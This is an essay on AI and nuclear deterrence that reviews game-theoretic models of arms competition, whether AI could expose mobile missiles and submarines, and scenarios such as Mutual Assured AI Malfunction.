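Launch on warning and pre-delegation alarm a rival even if it trusts the lagging state's leaders, because a radar could give a false warning or an officer could misjudge the situation. Attacks on satellites and sensors are the most provocative countermeasures because they are acts of war, while the others are preparations for war.

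Decoys and hardening are the countermeasures least likely to provoke a rival because they cannot hurt anyone. An inflatable launcher has no missile, and a concrete shelter is useful only after somebody else attacks. Neither gives an officer new authority to fire or leaves a leader less time to decide. An observer who identifies them correctly can also tell that they are defensive, which is not true of an extra missile.

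These countermeasures may be difficult to identify correctly. A good decoy looks like a real launcher, so the rival may conclude that the arsenal has grown. Empty silos could have the same effect, which is one reason to interpret China's silo building cautiously. A rival that wants to be able to disarm the lagging state will also dislike anything that helps that state's missiles survive. But the rival loses only an option to attack, and its own deterrent is as safe as before.

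### A game in which restraint depends on trust

A simple game shows how two governments, A and B, can end up competing even though both prefer restraint. Each decides whether to deploy AI that could threaten the other's nuclear forces. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A deploys** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

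Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both. But suppose A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*. The expected payoffs for A are:

- restraint: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- deployment: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p*, the probability that the rival holds back, must be above 2/3. A government that is 60 per cent confident that its rival will hold back will deploy, even though it would prefer that neither side did.

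Suppose the payoff from lone restraint falls from 0 to −4, perhaps because the restrained state could lose its nuclear deterrent. The expected payoff from restraint becomes 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 4, and the threshold rises to 6/7, about 86 per cent. Both governments still like mutual restraint best, and they need more trust only because misplaced trust has become more dangerous.

Decoys and hardening have the opposite effect. If a restrained state's missiles would probably survive anyway, misjudging its rival would do it less harm, so it would need much less trust to show restraint. The payoff from lone restraint might be 1, for example, which would lower the threshold to 1/2. If the payoff were 2, restraint would be at least as good as deployment whatever the rival did.

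Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Fearon thinks communication should easily solve it, and finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the best outcome if coordination were their only problem. AI makes this solution less reliable. A government that planned to deploy would still promise restraint, because its payoff would be 3 rather than 2 if its rival held back. The rival would want to verify the promise, which is difficult with software.

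The payoffs may also favor cooperation less than the game assumes. If deploying alone had a payoff of 5, each side would do better by deploying, whatever the other side did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which trust alone doesn't help and the two sides need an agreement they can enforce. Which game is closer to reality depends on how much a state would gain from being the only one able to find its rival's missiles.

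### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The choice above is about deploying technology, but in a crisis governments may also face a choice about whether to attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of an attack could grow until it caused one. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980 edition), which introduces the problem with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

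In Schelling's first model, these fears do not build on one another. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side has a known probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through accident or irrationality. Waiting is therefore worth (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P* and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *P*), so waiting is better as long as *P* is below 0.5.

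More generally, both sides wait only if *P*, the chance of an irrational or accidental attack, stays below 1 − *h* for each of them, where *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack. If either side is over that limit, both attack. Below it, worrying about each other's worries doesn't make an attack more likely. Better targeting could raise *h* and so lower the limit. At *h* = 0.9, for example, the limit would be only 10 per cent.

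Fearon notes that the political scientist Robert Powell found no reciprocal fear of this kind between rational adversaries. Schelling did find it once he gave the players imperfect warning systems. Such a system can miss an attacking aircraft by taking it for a seagull, or raise a false alarm by taking a seagull for an aircraft. For a given amount of money and ingenuity, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A state that thinks an attack has become more likely will therefore accept more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has a reason to do the same.

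Suppose each side starts with a 1 per cent chance of launching by mistake, and adds half a percentage point for every percentage point of danger it sees in the other. Both settle at 2 per cent. If each adds nine-tenths of a point instead, they settle at 10 per cent. A fairly small change in how strongly each side reacts makes a large difference to the risk.

This is the danger when both states have launch-on-warning forces, and AI in early warning could reduce or increase it. Software that reduced both false alarms and missed attacks would make both states safer, even if only one of them had it. If it only produced alarms sooner, leaders would have to decide earlier with no better evidence. A rival could not easily tell which kind of software the other state had.

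### Bargains that a stronger rival will not keep

A state may also have a reason to fight when it is sure nobody plans to attack it. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. He calls this a commitment problem because the rising state cannot bind itself to keep offering today's terms.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each year's value counts for 90 per cent of the year before, so the whole stream is worth 10. The lagging state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only 30 per cent from next year, and a war would cost it 1. Attacking now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the lagging state.

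If the lagging state waits, its rival can at most concede everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year the rival need offer only what the lagging state could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, or 1.8 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth 2.8 at best, and attacking is better. The rival would happily promise more, but nobody can hold it to the promise. In Fearon's general version, preventive war is rational for the declining state if

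δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the discount factor (0.9 here) and *c* is the declining state's cost of war.

The result depends heavily on the cost of war. If the war cost 5, attacking now would be worth nothing, and even a single year of concessions would be better. A nuclear war would cost far more than 5, so Fearon's model gives little reason to expect a lagging state to start one over a rival's growing lead in AI. It gives more reason to expect less costly steps, such as sabotaging AI projects or changing its nuclear posture while the state can still bargain from strength.

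Fearon also points out that a declining state would not need to fight now if it could commit to fighting later instead of giving in. An asymmetric escalation posture or an automated launch system might be an attempt to make such a commitment. The lagging state may intend it to avoid war, while its rival sees forces arranged for early nuclear use.

First-strike advantages create a related problem. Let *p*f be one state's chance of winning if it attacks first, and *p*s its chance if the other side does. If *p*f − *p*s is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful settlement is secure, because at least one side will gain by attacking. Powell (2006) argued that this problem and preventive war share the same basic mechanism. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. He writes that even in July 1914, leaders who held extreme views about the value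 of striking first did not reason that no peaceful settlement would be secure. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages make other disputes harder to settle, by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would keep.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear systems

In a war, a state could threaten its rival's nuclear forces without meaning to, because many sensors and communications systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. This overlap is known as entanglement. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018), who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten these shared systems, including satellites and other equipment far from the fighting.

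American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear missile attacks, and they can trigger missile defences. A state losing a conventional war might attack one of these satellites to help its conventional missiles get past those defences. The attack would also weaken the American ability to see a nuclear attack coming.

Acton describes three ways this could lead to nuclear use. The first is crisis instability, the pressure to use nuclear forces before losing them. The second is misinterpreted warning, in which the victim takes an attack meant to affect the conventional war as preparation for a nuclear one. The third is what he calls the damage-limitation window. A state that hopes to limit the harm from a nuclear war by destroying or intercepting enemy missiles may fear that it will soon lose the sensors it needs, and act while it still has them. This pressure can affect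 the stronger state even if its own missiles are safe.

Missiles can be entangled as well as sensors. China's DF-26 can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines American forces hunting conventional DF-26s and destroying nuclear ones by mistake. AI could make this accident more likely, because software that recognises the launcher may not identify the warhead, and faster targeting could destroy more launchers before anyone noticed the error.

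SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so an attack on nuclear-related systems does not automatically lead to nuclear use. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had little reason to think that its drones were preparing the way for a nuclear strike. They would have more reason to think so if the United States carried out the same attack.

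### Whether AI competition is an arms race

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in a 2021 article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, that competition in AI is not an arms race. He reasoned that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon, and that military spending on it was too small to resemble the great arms races of the past. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons for governing AI, and found that scholars tend to reject the arms race label for AI competition as a whole. They do accept that it could include an arms race in military applications, a view Hatz also finds in later work by Scharre.

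Zatsepina is more willing than Scharre to use the term "arms race". She argues that fear of falling behind pushes the major powers to develop and deploy AI pre-emptively, much as in an arms race. They disagree partly because she is writing about nuclear and other military systems, while Scharre's argument covers AI in general.

Scharre's point is a useful correction to talk of a single race that one country will win, but a security dilemma does not require an arms race. A lagging state could adopt launch on warning in response to one new tracking system, even if military budgets stayed flat. The dilemma may be worse because AI is general-purpose, so progress in one country's civilian laboratories can alarm foreign generals who expect its army to adopt the technology. A government's restraint in its military programmes might also reassure nobody while its companies keep improving the underlying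 technology.

A different objection is that arms races seldom lead to war. The United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear weapons for four decades without fighting each other directly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition by showing what works on the battlefield. But they say the effect on the likelihood of war between great powers depends partly on whether the technology favours attack or defence. Fearon adds that some offensive technologies may even discourage war. If they make both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care most about survival may prefer not to risk fighting.

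These are good reasons to doubt that AI competition will lead governments to choose war. They apply less to false alarms and unauthorised launches, which become more likely when forces are on high alert, even if no one wants a war.

### Countermeasures that restore stability

Some countermeasures could make both sides safer. If the leading state's AI has cast doubt on the lagging state's second-strike capability, restoring that capability removes the leading state's temptation to attack and the lagging state's reason to fire early. On this view, the leading state should welcome some of these countermeasures.

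Schelling noted that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual disarmament advice to have fewer missiles. If one missile can destroy only one other, two large forces of equal size can be more stable than two small ones, because more missiles survive an attack on a larger arsenal. But when each missile carries several warheads, an attacker can aim more than one at every target, and having more missiles may tempt it to strike first.

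Schelling also thought that a state could benefit from helping an opponent feel secure. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can't do business without it. By the same logic, a state might gain from paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or from visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise. For a state ahead in AI, that might mean keeping surveillance drones away from areas where its rival bases mobile missiles.

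Not all of the countermeasures in the table restore stability in this sense. A hidden or well-protected missile makes retaliation more certain and lets its owner wait, but launch on warning makes retaliation more certain only if the owner acts quickly. In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces that did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm, a requirement that launch on warning does not meet.

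The leading state still has to accept that its rival can retaliate, and a government that hopes to limit damage by destroying enemy missiles may build new weapons to regain the ability to do so. States can also change launch rules faster than they can build forces, so they are likely to change the rules first, even though doing so is more dangerous.

How long a lagging state would have to rely on faster launch procedures depends on how well it can still hide its missiles. In a 2025 essay that Rendall and colleagues cite, Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an attacker with superintelligent AI. If he is right and governments believe him, a lagging state could choose decoys and better-hidden launchers instead.

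## Technical studies of whether AI can expose nuclear forces

To destroy a hidden nuclear weapon, an attacker must detect an object, identify it as a missile launcher or a submarine, track it continuously, send its position to a weapon, and strike before it has moved too far. If any one of these steps fails, the target survives.

AI could speed up the analysis of sensor data, which would mainly improve identification. It could also speed up engineering, making satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors cheap enough to buy in very large numbers. The sceptical studies are mostly about the analysis software, while the most pessimistic recent predictions depend on cheap hardware, so the two camps disagree less directly than they seem to.

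### The pessimistic case

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known version of the argument in a 2017 article, *The New Era of Counterforce*. They argued that more accurate missiles had made hardened silos easier to destroy, and that better sensors and data analysis were making mobile launchers and submarines easier to find. Greater accuracy would also let an attacker use much smaller warheads and kill far fewer civilians, which might make leaders more willing to consider a first strike.

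A year later, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, which drew on workshops with AI and nuclear experts. They concluded that AI could strain nuclear stability by 2040 even with modest technical progress, partly because of what adversaries might believe AI could do. The report is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the wide use of large language models.

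*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the newest argument, that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive at the necessary scale. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a state that relies on interceptors will lose the competition. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the advantage reverses, and a lagging state can no longer protect itself just by building more missiles.

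Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer analysis, estimates that a state could reach this position two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. Whether that estimate is plausible depends on what a strike would require against each kind of force.

### Mobile launchers

Mobile launchers usually drive on roads, where satellites can detect them. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from the echoes a moving satellite collects, works at night and through cloud. According to Pimpale, such satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, so crews can shelter during each pass and drive in between. More satellites would close the gaps. Pimpale thinks the United States could build a constellation that tracks lorries continuously across a whole country, even without a lead in AI. It plans to begin launching one in 2028.

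AI does more for identification, because software can search thousands of images for launchers and compare radar pictures with photographs. But the software can only analyze what the sensors collect. According to a research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation (2021), space-based radar has three modes, one of which detects only moving targets, while another has a limited field of view. A launcher that parks may therefore disappear from one mode, and using another to find it may leave other launchers unobserved. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that scholars have vastly underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they implicitly assume that crews will operate their launchers badly.

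Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an attacker would struggle with the later steps. It would have to track all the launchers at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons, and then wait for the weapons to arrive, by which time the launchers would have moved.

To illustrate the effect of the delay, suppose a launcher can drive in any direction at 40 km/h and one weapon destroys any launcher within 3.5 km of where it lands. The launcher could be anywhere in an area of π × (speed × delay)², which grows with the square of the delay.

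| Time since last sighting | Farthest distance travelled | Possible area on open ground | Fewest weapons to cover that area | Possible stretch of a single road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 sq km | 1 | 6.7 km |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 sq km | 9 | 20 km |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 sq km | 33 | 40 km |

Suppose an image is 5 minutes old when it reaches an analyst, who takes an hour to find a mobile launcher in it. Commanders then take 3 minutes to order a strike, and the missile flies for 20 minutes. It arrives 88 minutes after the image was taken, when the launcher could be anywhere in about 10,800 square km. Software that found the launcher almost instantly would cut the delay to 28 minutes and the area to about 1,100 square km.

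That is a tenfold improvement, but improving the software further would achieve almost nothing, because the missile's 20-minute flight alone leaves an area of about 560 square km. One good sighting is therefore much less useful than continuous tracking. To get down to 35 square km, the attacker would need weapons based much closer, or a sensor that kept watching during the flight and a missile that could change its aim on the way.

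Roads make the attacker's task easier. A launcher on a road without junctions can only go forwards or backwards, so after 30 minutes six weapons would cover every place it could be, although each junction adds another branch to search. Rough terrain slows the launcher, and at 15 km/h the area it could reach in 30 minutes is about 177 square km. But mountains also block satellite radar, which points sideways, so the last sighting may be older.

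Decoys multiply the number of weapons an attacker needs. With four convincing decoys for every launcher, the attacker would need five weapons after a 5-minute delay and 165 after a 30-minute delay.

Having to track every launcher at once makes success even less likely. If an attacker has a 98 per cent chance of tracking each of 50 launchers at the chosen moment, and the chances are independent, it will track all 50 only about 36 per cent of the time.

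The defender can also improve its hiding places. Pimpale describes spending weeks or months covering remote roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar, and opaque fabric, which blocks cameras. The attacker might respond with satellite lasers that detect exhaust gas, and the defender might then use sealed tunnels or electric launchers. Pimpale accepts that many launchers could survive this contest, but the defender would have turned a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one.

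None of this protects launchers that stay in their bases. Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, according to Pimpale, so an attacker that achieved surprise would not need to track them. A state that feared such an attack could keep its launchers on patrol all the time, but that would alarm its rival.

The same doubts apply to the new conventional-missile launchers of the US Army and Marine Corps. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats it as an open question whether they could survive against the Chinese military.

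### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most light, so sound is the main way to detect them. The United States nevertheless seems to have tracked much of the Soviet missile submarine fleet during the Cold War. Underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom gave rough positions, which aircraft and attack submarines then narrowed down. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Submarines have since become quieter. In 2018 a retired senior naval intelligence officer doubted that, at the start of a crisis, the United States could be highly certain of finding even China's missile submarines, which are noisier than Russia's.

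Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that analysts most often expect to change this. Sanchez expects only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, to improve detection, and expects that improvement to be incremental. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, which presents the same research, Sanchez explained that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that now limit detection. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

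Physics limits how well sensors can detect submarines. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range leaves only an eighth of it. Lasers can find submarines down to about 200 metres but cannot penetrate cloud. Radar satellites search for a submarine's wake, which is faint unless the submarine is shallow or moving fast.

Passive sonar has to pick out the faint sound of a submarine from the noise of the ocean. Nuclear submarines are already so hard for one another to hear that they occasionally collide. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that better signal processing cannot fully make up for quieter submarines, because software tuned to detect more of them also raises more false alarms.

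To illustrate, an evolutionary gain might mean that AI extends the range at which a sensor can hear a submarine from 10 km to 12 km. At 10 km, each sensor covers 314 square km, so covering 10 million square km of ocean takes about 32,000 sensors. At 12 km, it takes about 22,000, which is a useful reduction but still an enormous network. For a submarine confined to 100,000 square km of coastal waters, the number of sensors falls from about 320 to 220.

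American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square km of ocean. Russia and China keep most of theirs in smaller areas near home, known as bastions. This makes their submarines look more exposed, but an attacker would have to place and maintain sensors in waters guarded by Russian or Chinese ships, aircraft and mines. Stefanick argues that a state can install new sensors and underwater drones more easily near its own coast, where they help to protect its submarines, than in a distant rival's waters. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least the next 20 years.

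An underwater drone that tracks a submarine after detection must be quiet and carry enough power for a long voyage, and Horowitz doubts that small vehicles can do both well enough. Such drones would also struggle to report what they found, because underwater communication is slow and difficult. Even monitoring British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

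China is trying to overcome some of these problems. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) described its plan for a "Transparent Ocean" network, which would have five layers: seabed sensors joined by cables, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI that combines their data. Horowitz said the system was still in development and that the difficulty of undersea communication made a fully transparent ocean unlikely. He still thought the network could threaten American undersea superiority over time, especially close to China.

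Pimpale agrees that no single sensor would be decisive but thinks a combination could be. A state with a large enough AI lead might build a useful sensor network in two to four years, because much of the work is in software and simulation. The attacker could also choose a day with clear weather for its lasers. A defender would need at least five to seven years to bring new submarines into service, even with AI doing most of the design.

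Sanchez and Stefanick have the stronger case on detection because they examine the sensors, while Pimpale offers no calculation showing that the combined network would work. But Stefanick assumes that the United States and its rivals will improve their technology at roughly the same pace, so the forecast can't rule out Pimpale's scenario, which depends on one side moving far ahead.

### Command networks

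Most parts of a command network don't move, but an attacker still has to complete a version of the same five steps. It must find the computers and communication links, identify their weaknesses, keep its access secret while the defender updates the system, get instructions to any software it has planted, and disable the network at the right moment.

AI helps most with finding weaknesses, because this work can be done entirely on a computer. Pimpale points to the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's AI model Mythos discovered, but thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack an early-warning system outright. The attacker might instead be able to confuse the operators, slow them down or make them doubt a real warning.

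Many nuclear command systems have no connection to the internet, although the Stuxnet computer worm reached isolated systems too. But an attacker risks discovery each time it probes a system, and the defender can then repair the flaw. In an essay in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon recommends stricter isolation and suggests protecting communications with printed tables of random codes. He adds that an attack on communications would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

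A short disruption could keep a state that relies on launch on warning from retaliating in time. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order retaliation, while missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes. These missiles depend little on AI. Pimpale considers weakening launch on warning the most achievable of the capabilities a disarming strike would need, and the least dependent on AI research.

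### Missile defence

A missile defence system has to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys, track them, send their positions to interceptors and hit the warheads. AI could help to pick out the warheads and assign interceptors to them, but it cannot make up for a shortage of interceptors.

The United States has 44 interceptors for nationwide defence, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. If each interceptor's chance is independent of the others, firing four at a warhead would stop it about 96 per cent of the time. At four per warhead, the United States could engage only 11 warheads, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all, whereas a single surviving submarine could launch dozens.

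Pimpale's answer is to mass-produce interceptors. About 100,000 of them in orbit might cost $20 billion, or $200,000 each, and cheaper ground-based interceptors and lasers would help. Building the whole system would take three to five years. It might stop the few dozen warheads left after a largely successful first strike, but it would not stop an intact arsenal.

### What the two-to-five-year estimate assumes

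Pimpale sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038, when AI can do most programming and almost all routine office work. Either the United States or China is well ahead, and its AI helps extend the lead. The attacker can turn new designs into mass-produced weapons and answer each countermeasure faster than the defender can devise the next. Pimpale doesn't specify how large a lead would be "sufficient", which makes the estimate hard to test.

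The assumption about AI is probably the easiest to accept. Pimpale identifies production as the main technical uncertainty, because manufacturing depends on practical knowledge that workers have never written down and that would be hard for AI to learn.

The financial evidence supports a smaller fall in costs than the predicted tenfold one. Pimpale found that two American space launch companies spent 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development, and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI eliminated all of that spending, total costs would fall by a factor of two at one company and about three at the other. A tenfold fall would also require AI to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. AI might reduce the part of those costs that goes to engineers and testing, but the rest pays for materials and physical work.

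It is also hard to see how the attacker could achieve surprise. The strike is easiest when the defender's launchers are in garrison and most of its submarines are in port, but a state that saw its rival putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit would be unlikely to leave them there. Pimpale acknowledges that nobody could hide such a programme and suggests that the leading state might build openly and use its advantage to coerce its rival without attacking. The defender would then have several years to respond, and the covered roads would take only months to build.

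### Countermeasures that advanced AI would struggle to beat

Fearon accepts for the sake of argument that AI may become far more intelligent than people, but still doubts that it could make a disarming strike reliable. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right on the first try. Since nobody could rehearse the whole attack, even a very capable AI would have no sound way to estimate the attack's chances of success.

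A more intelligent attacker is also no better at predicting a random choice. Fearon gives the example of a general who picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in private. A launcher crew could choose its next hiding place the same way, and an AI that could not see the coin would have to search every possible site.

A defender could also stop relying on forces that its rival has learned to find. It could keep bombers in the air, or put missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not reach them. If missile defences improved, it might hide weapons on the seabed or inside the attacker's own country. These methods might preserve the ability to retaliate, but some would themselves be frightening. A government that discovered a hidden nuclear weapon on its territory would probably not see it as defensive. Fearon warns that efforts to restore a second-strike capability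 may increase other dangers.

Geist came to a similar view in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, five years after his report with Lohn. According to Fearon's summary, Geist argues that an attacker may never be able to combine its sensor data into a picture reliable enough for a disarming strike, even with quantum computers. Some of the necessary information is missing, and the defender can make the problem harder with decoys and other deception, probably using AI of its own. Even a better algorithm can't distinguish a decoy from a real launcher if both give off the same signals.

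The attacker Pimpale describes doesn't need to find every weapon, because it expects missile defence to stop the ones it misses. This answers part of Geist's argument, but the whole plan then depends on an interceptor network that does not yet exist. Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike, and no one could test it against a real retaliatory attack.

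Fearon thinks AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against a state that failed to adapt. He considers a planned attack unlikely even then, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

### What public studies can show

Public studies can identify physical limits, such as how quickly a magnetic signal fades, and can check whether a proposed system needs 300 sensors or 30,000. They cannot establish how well the United States tracks Chinese submarines today, because that depends on data that both governments keep secret, and the secrecy can hide failures as well as successes. Air University's *Mobile Nuclear Posture, CONUS Deployment Constraints, and Movement Security*, a US Air Force research page, describes finding, tracking and attacking adversaries' mobile missiles as a problem for the United States. That is weak evidence that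 the problem remains unsolved, since the Air Force might publish the same words if it had a secret solution.

Governments know more than outside scholars, but they also lack some of the facts. A state can measure how much noise its submarines make without knowing what its rival's software can detect. The rival knows how good its software is but not how many of the launchers it sees are decoys.

A lagging state may therefore respond to a capability that does not exist, for example with the risky automation that Horowitz's hypothesis predicts. This can be rational, because preparing for a threat that never appears wastes money and may alarm a rival, but ignoring a real one could leave the state without a deterrent. The state also has to decide early. If it expects a new submarine to take seven years and thinks its rival might have a tracking network in four, it cannot wait to see whether the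 network works. In Pimpale's view, major powers would have reasons to change their nuclear postures well before anyone had finished building the satellites or interceptors.

Visible equipment can cause the same reaction when its purpose is unclear. The United States deployed the THAAD missile defence system in South Korea, where it had an obvious use against North Korean missiles. Pimpale notes that China objected strongly because the system might also help distinguish real Chinese warheads from decoys in a nuclear war.

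## Scenarios in which one state nears a decisive AI lead

Some writers set aside doubts about whether AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, and ask what would happen if it overcame all the technical obstacles at once. Their scenarios begin with a state close to building artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. A rival expects the ASI to find ways to destroy or block its nuclear weapons, leaving the rival permanently without a deterrent.

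The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely. In many scenarios, a state gains it through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match competent people across all mental tasks. If AGI could do AI research, each generation might quickly build a better one, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion.

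A scenario can test whether an argument is coherent. It might show, for example, that a plan works only if the rival is too ignorant to notice a threat yet alert enough to race against it. It can't show how likely the outcome is, because its author chooses the assumptions and no government has yet faced a rival with superintelligent AI. Extra detail may make a scenario more convincing, but it also means more things have to happen as described.

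### Why the lagging state might strike first

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted the assumptions behind a race to acquire AGI and asked what else follows from them.

The case for racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) assumes that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. For the advantage to be decisive, that state's military power would have to rise very suddenly, because other states could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. ASI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

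A rational, well-informed China or Russia would see an American ASI project as a threat to its existence and would know that it had to act before the project succeeded. A full-scale nuclear attack would invite the destruction that the attacker was trying to avoid. Katzke and Futerman think a limited attack on data centres and chip factories is more plausible, using cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons. The attacker would hope that Washington also wanted to keep the war small.

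Better security wouldn't remove the danger. If foreign spies can steal the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), the rival keeps up and the leader gains little by racing, but a rival that can't steal them has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what ASI could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its project, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. Finally, China might hold back from war because it thought it could win the race, but the race would then have to be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

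This is a good reply to anyone who accepts both assumptions. It is a weaker guide to what China would do, because a rational government could see the danger and still decide that attacking a nuclear power was worse. As with Fearon's commitment problem, much depends on how much harm the attacker expects to suffer in the war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states losing an AI race regularly went to war, but they offer little evidence that an attack on American soil would stay limited.

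They describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, read the way their argument requires, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a state that thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above 1/9, compared with 2/3 in the stag hunt described earlier. The threshold is low because they assume a race would be disastrous even for the winner.

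Another of their examples leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own ASI and a 20 per cent risk that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that cared only about its own survival would race. If inspections could cut the 20 per cent risk to 5 per cent, the same government would hold back. Whether restraint is rational therefore depends a good deal on whether each state can check what the other is doing.

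### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Katzke and Futerman treat the lagging state's motive to attack as a reason not to race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the same motive could keep the peace. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has little reason to try.

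They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. **Espionage.** Spies learn what a rival's AI project is doing, for example by reading its developers' messages.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers tamper with training data, damage the model's weights or make its chips fail more often.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** Hackers delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
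4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or their power plants.
5. **Broader hostilities.** The state attacks many data centres or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect stability because they think sabotage is much easier than protection. A data centre above ground has no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. One worried rival is enough to disable a project, and sabotage can be hard to identify because training runs also go wrong by themselves.

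Hendrycks and colleagues don't think this standoff will stay stable on its own. They propose that states agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI might carry out some of those inspections, reporting only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets. They also propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. They intend the standoff to buy time for such arrangements, not to last for decades.

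The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a state under mutual assured destruction carries out its threat only after an enemy has attacked it. Under MAIM, the lagging state has to attack first, in peacetime, based on a judgement about what an AI system will soon be able to do.

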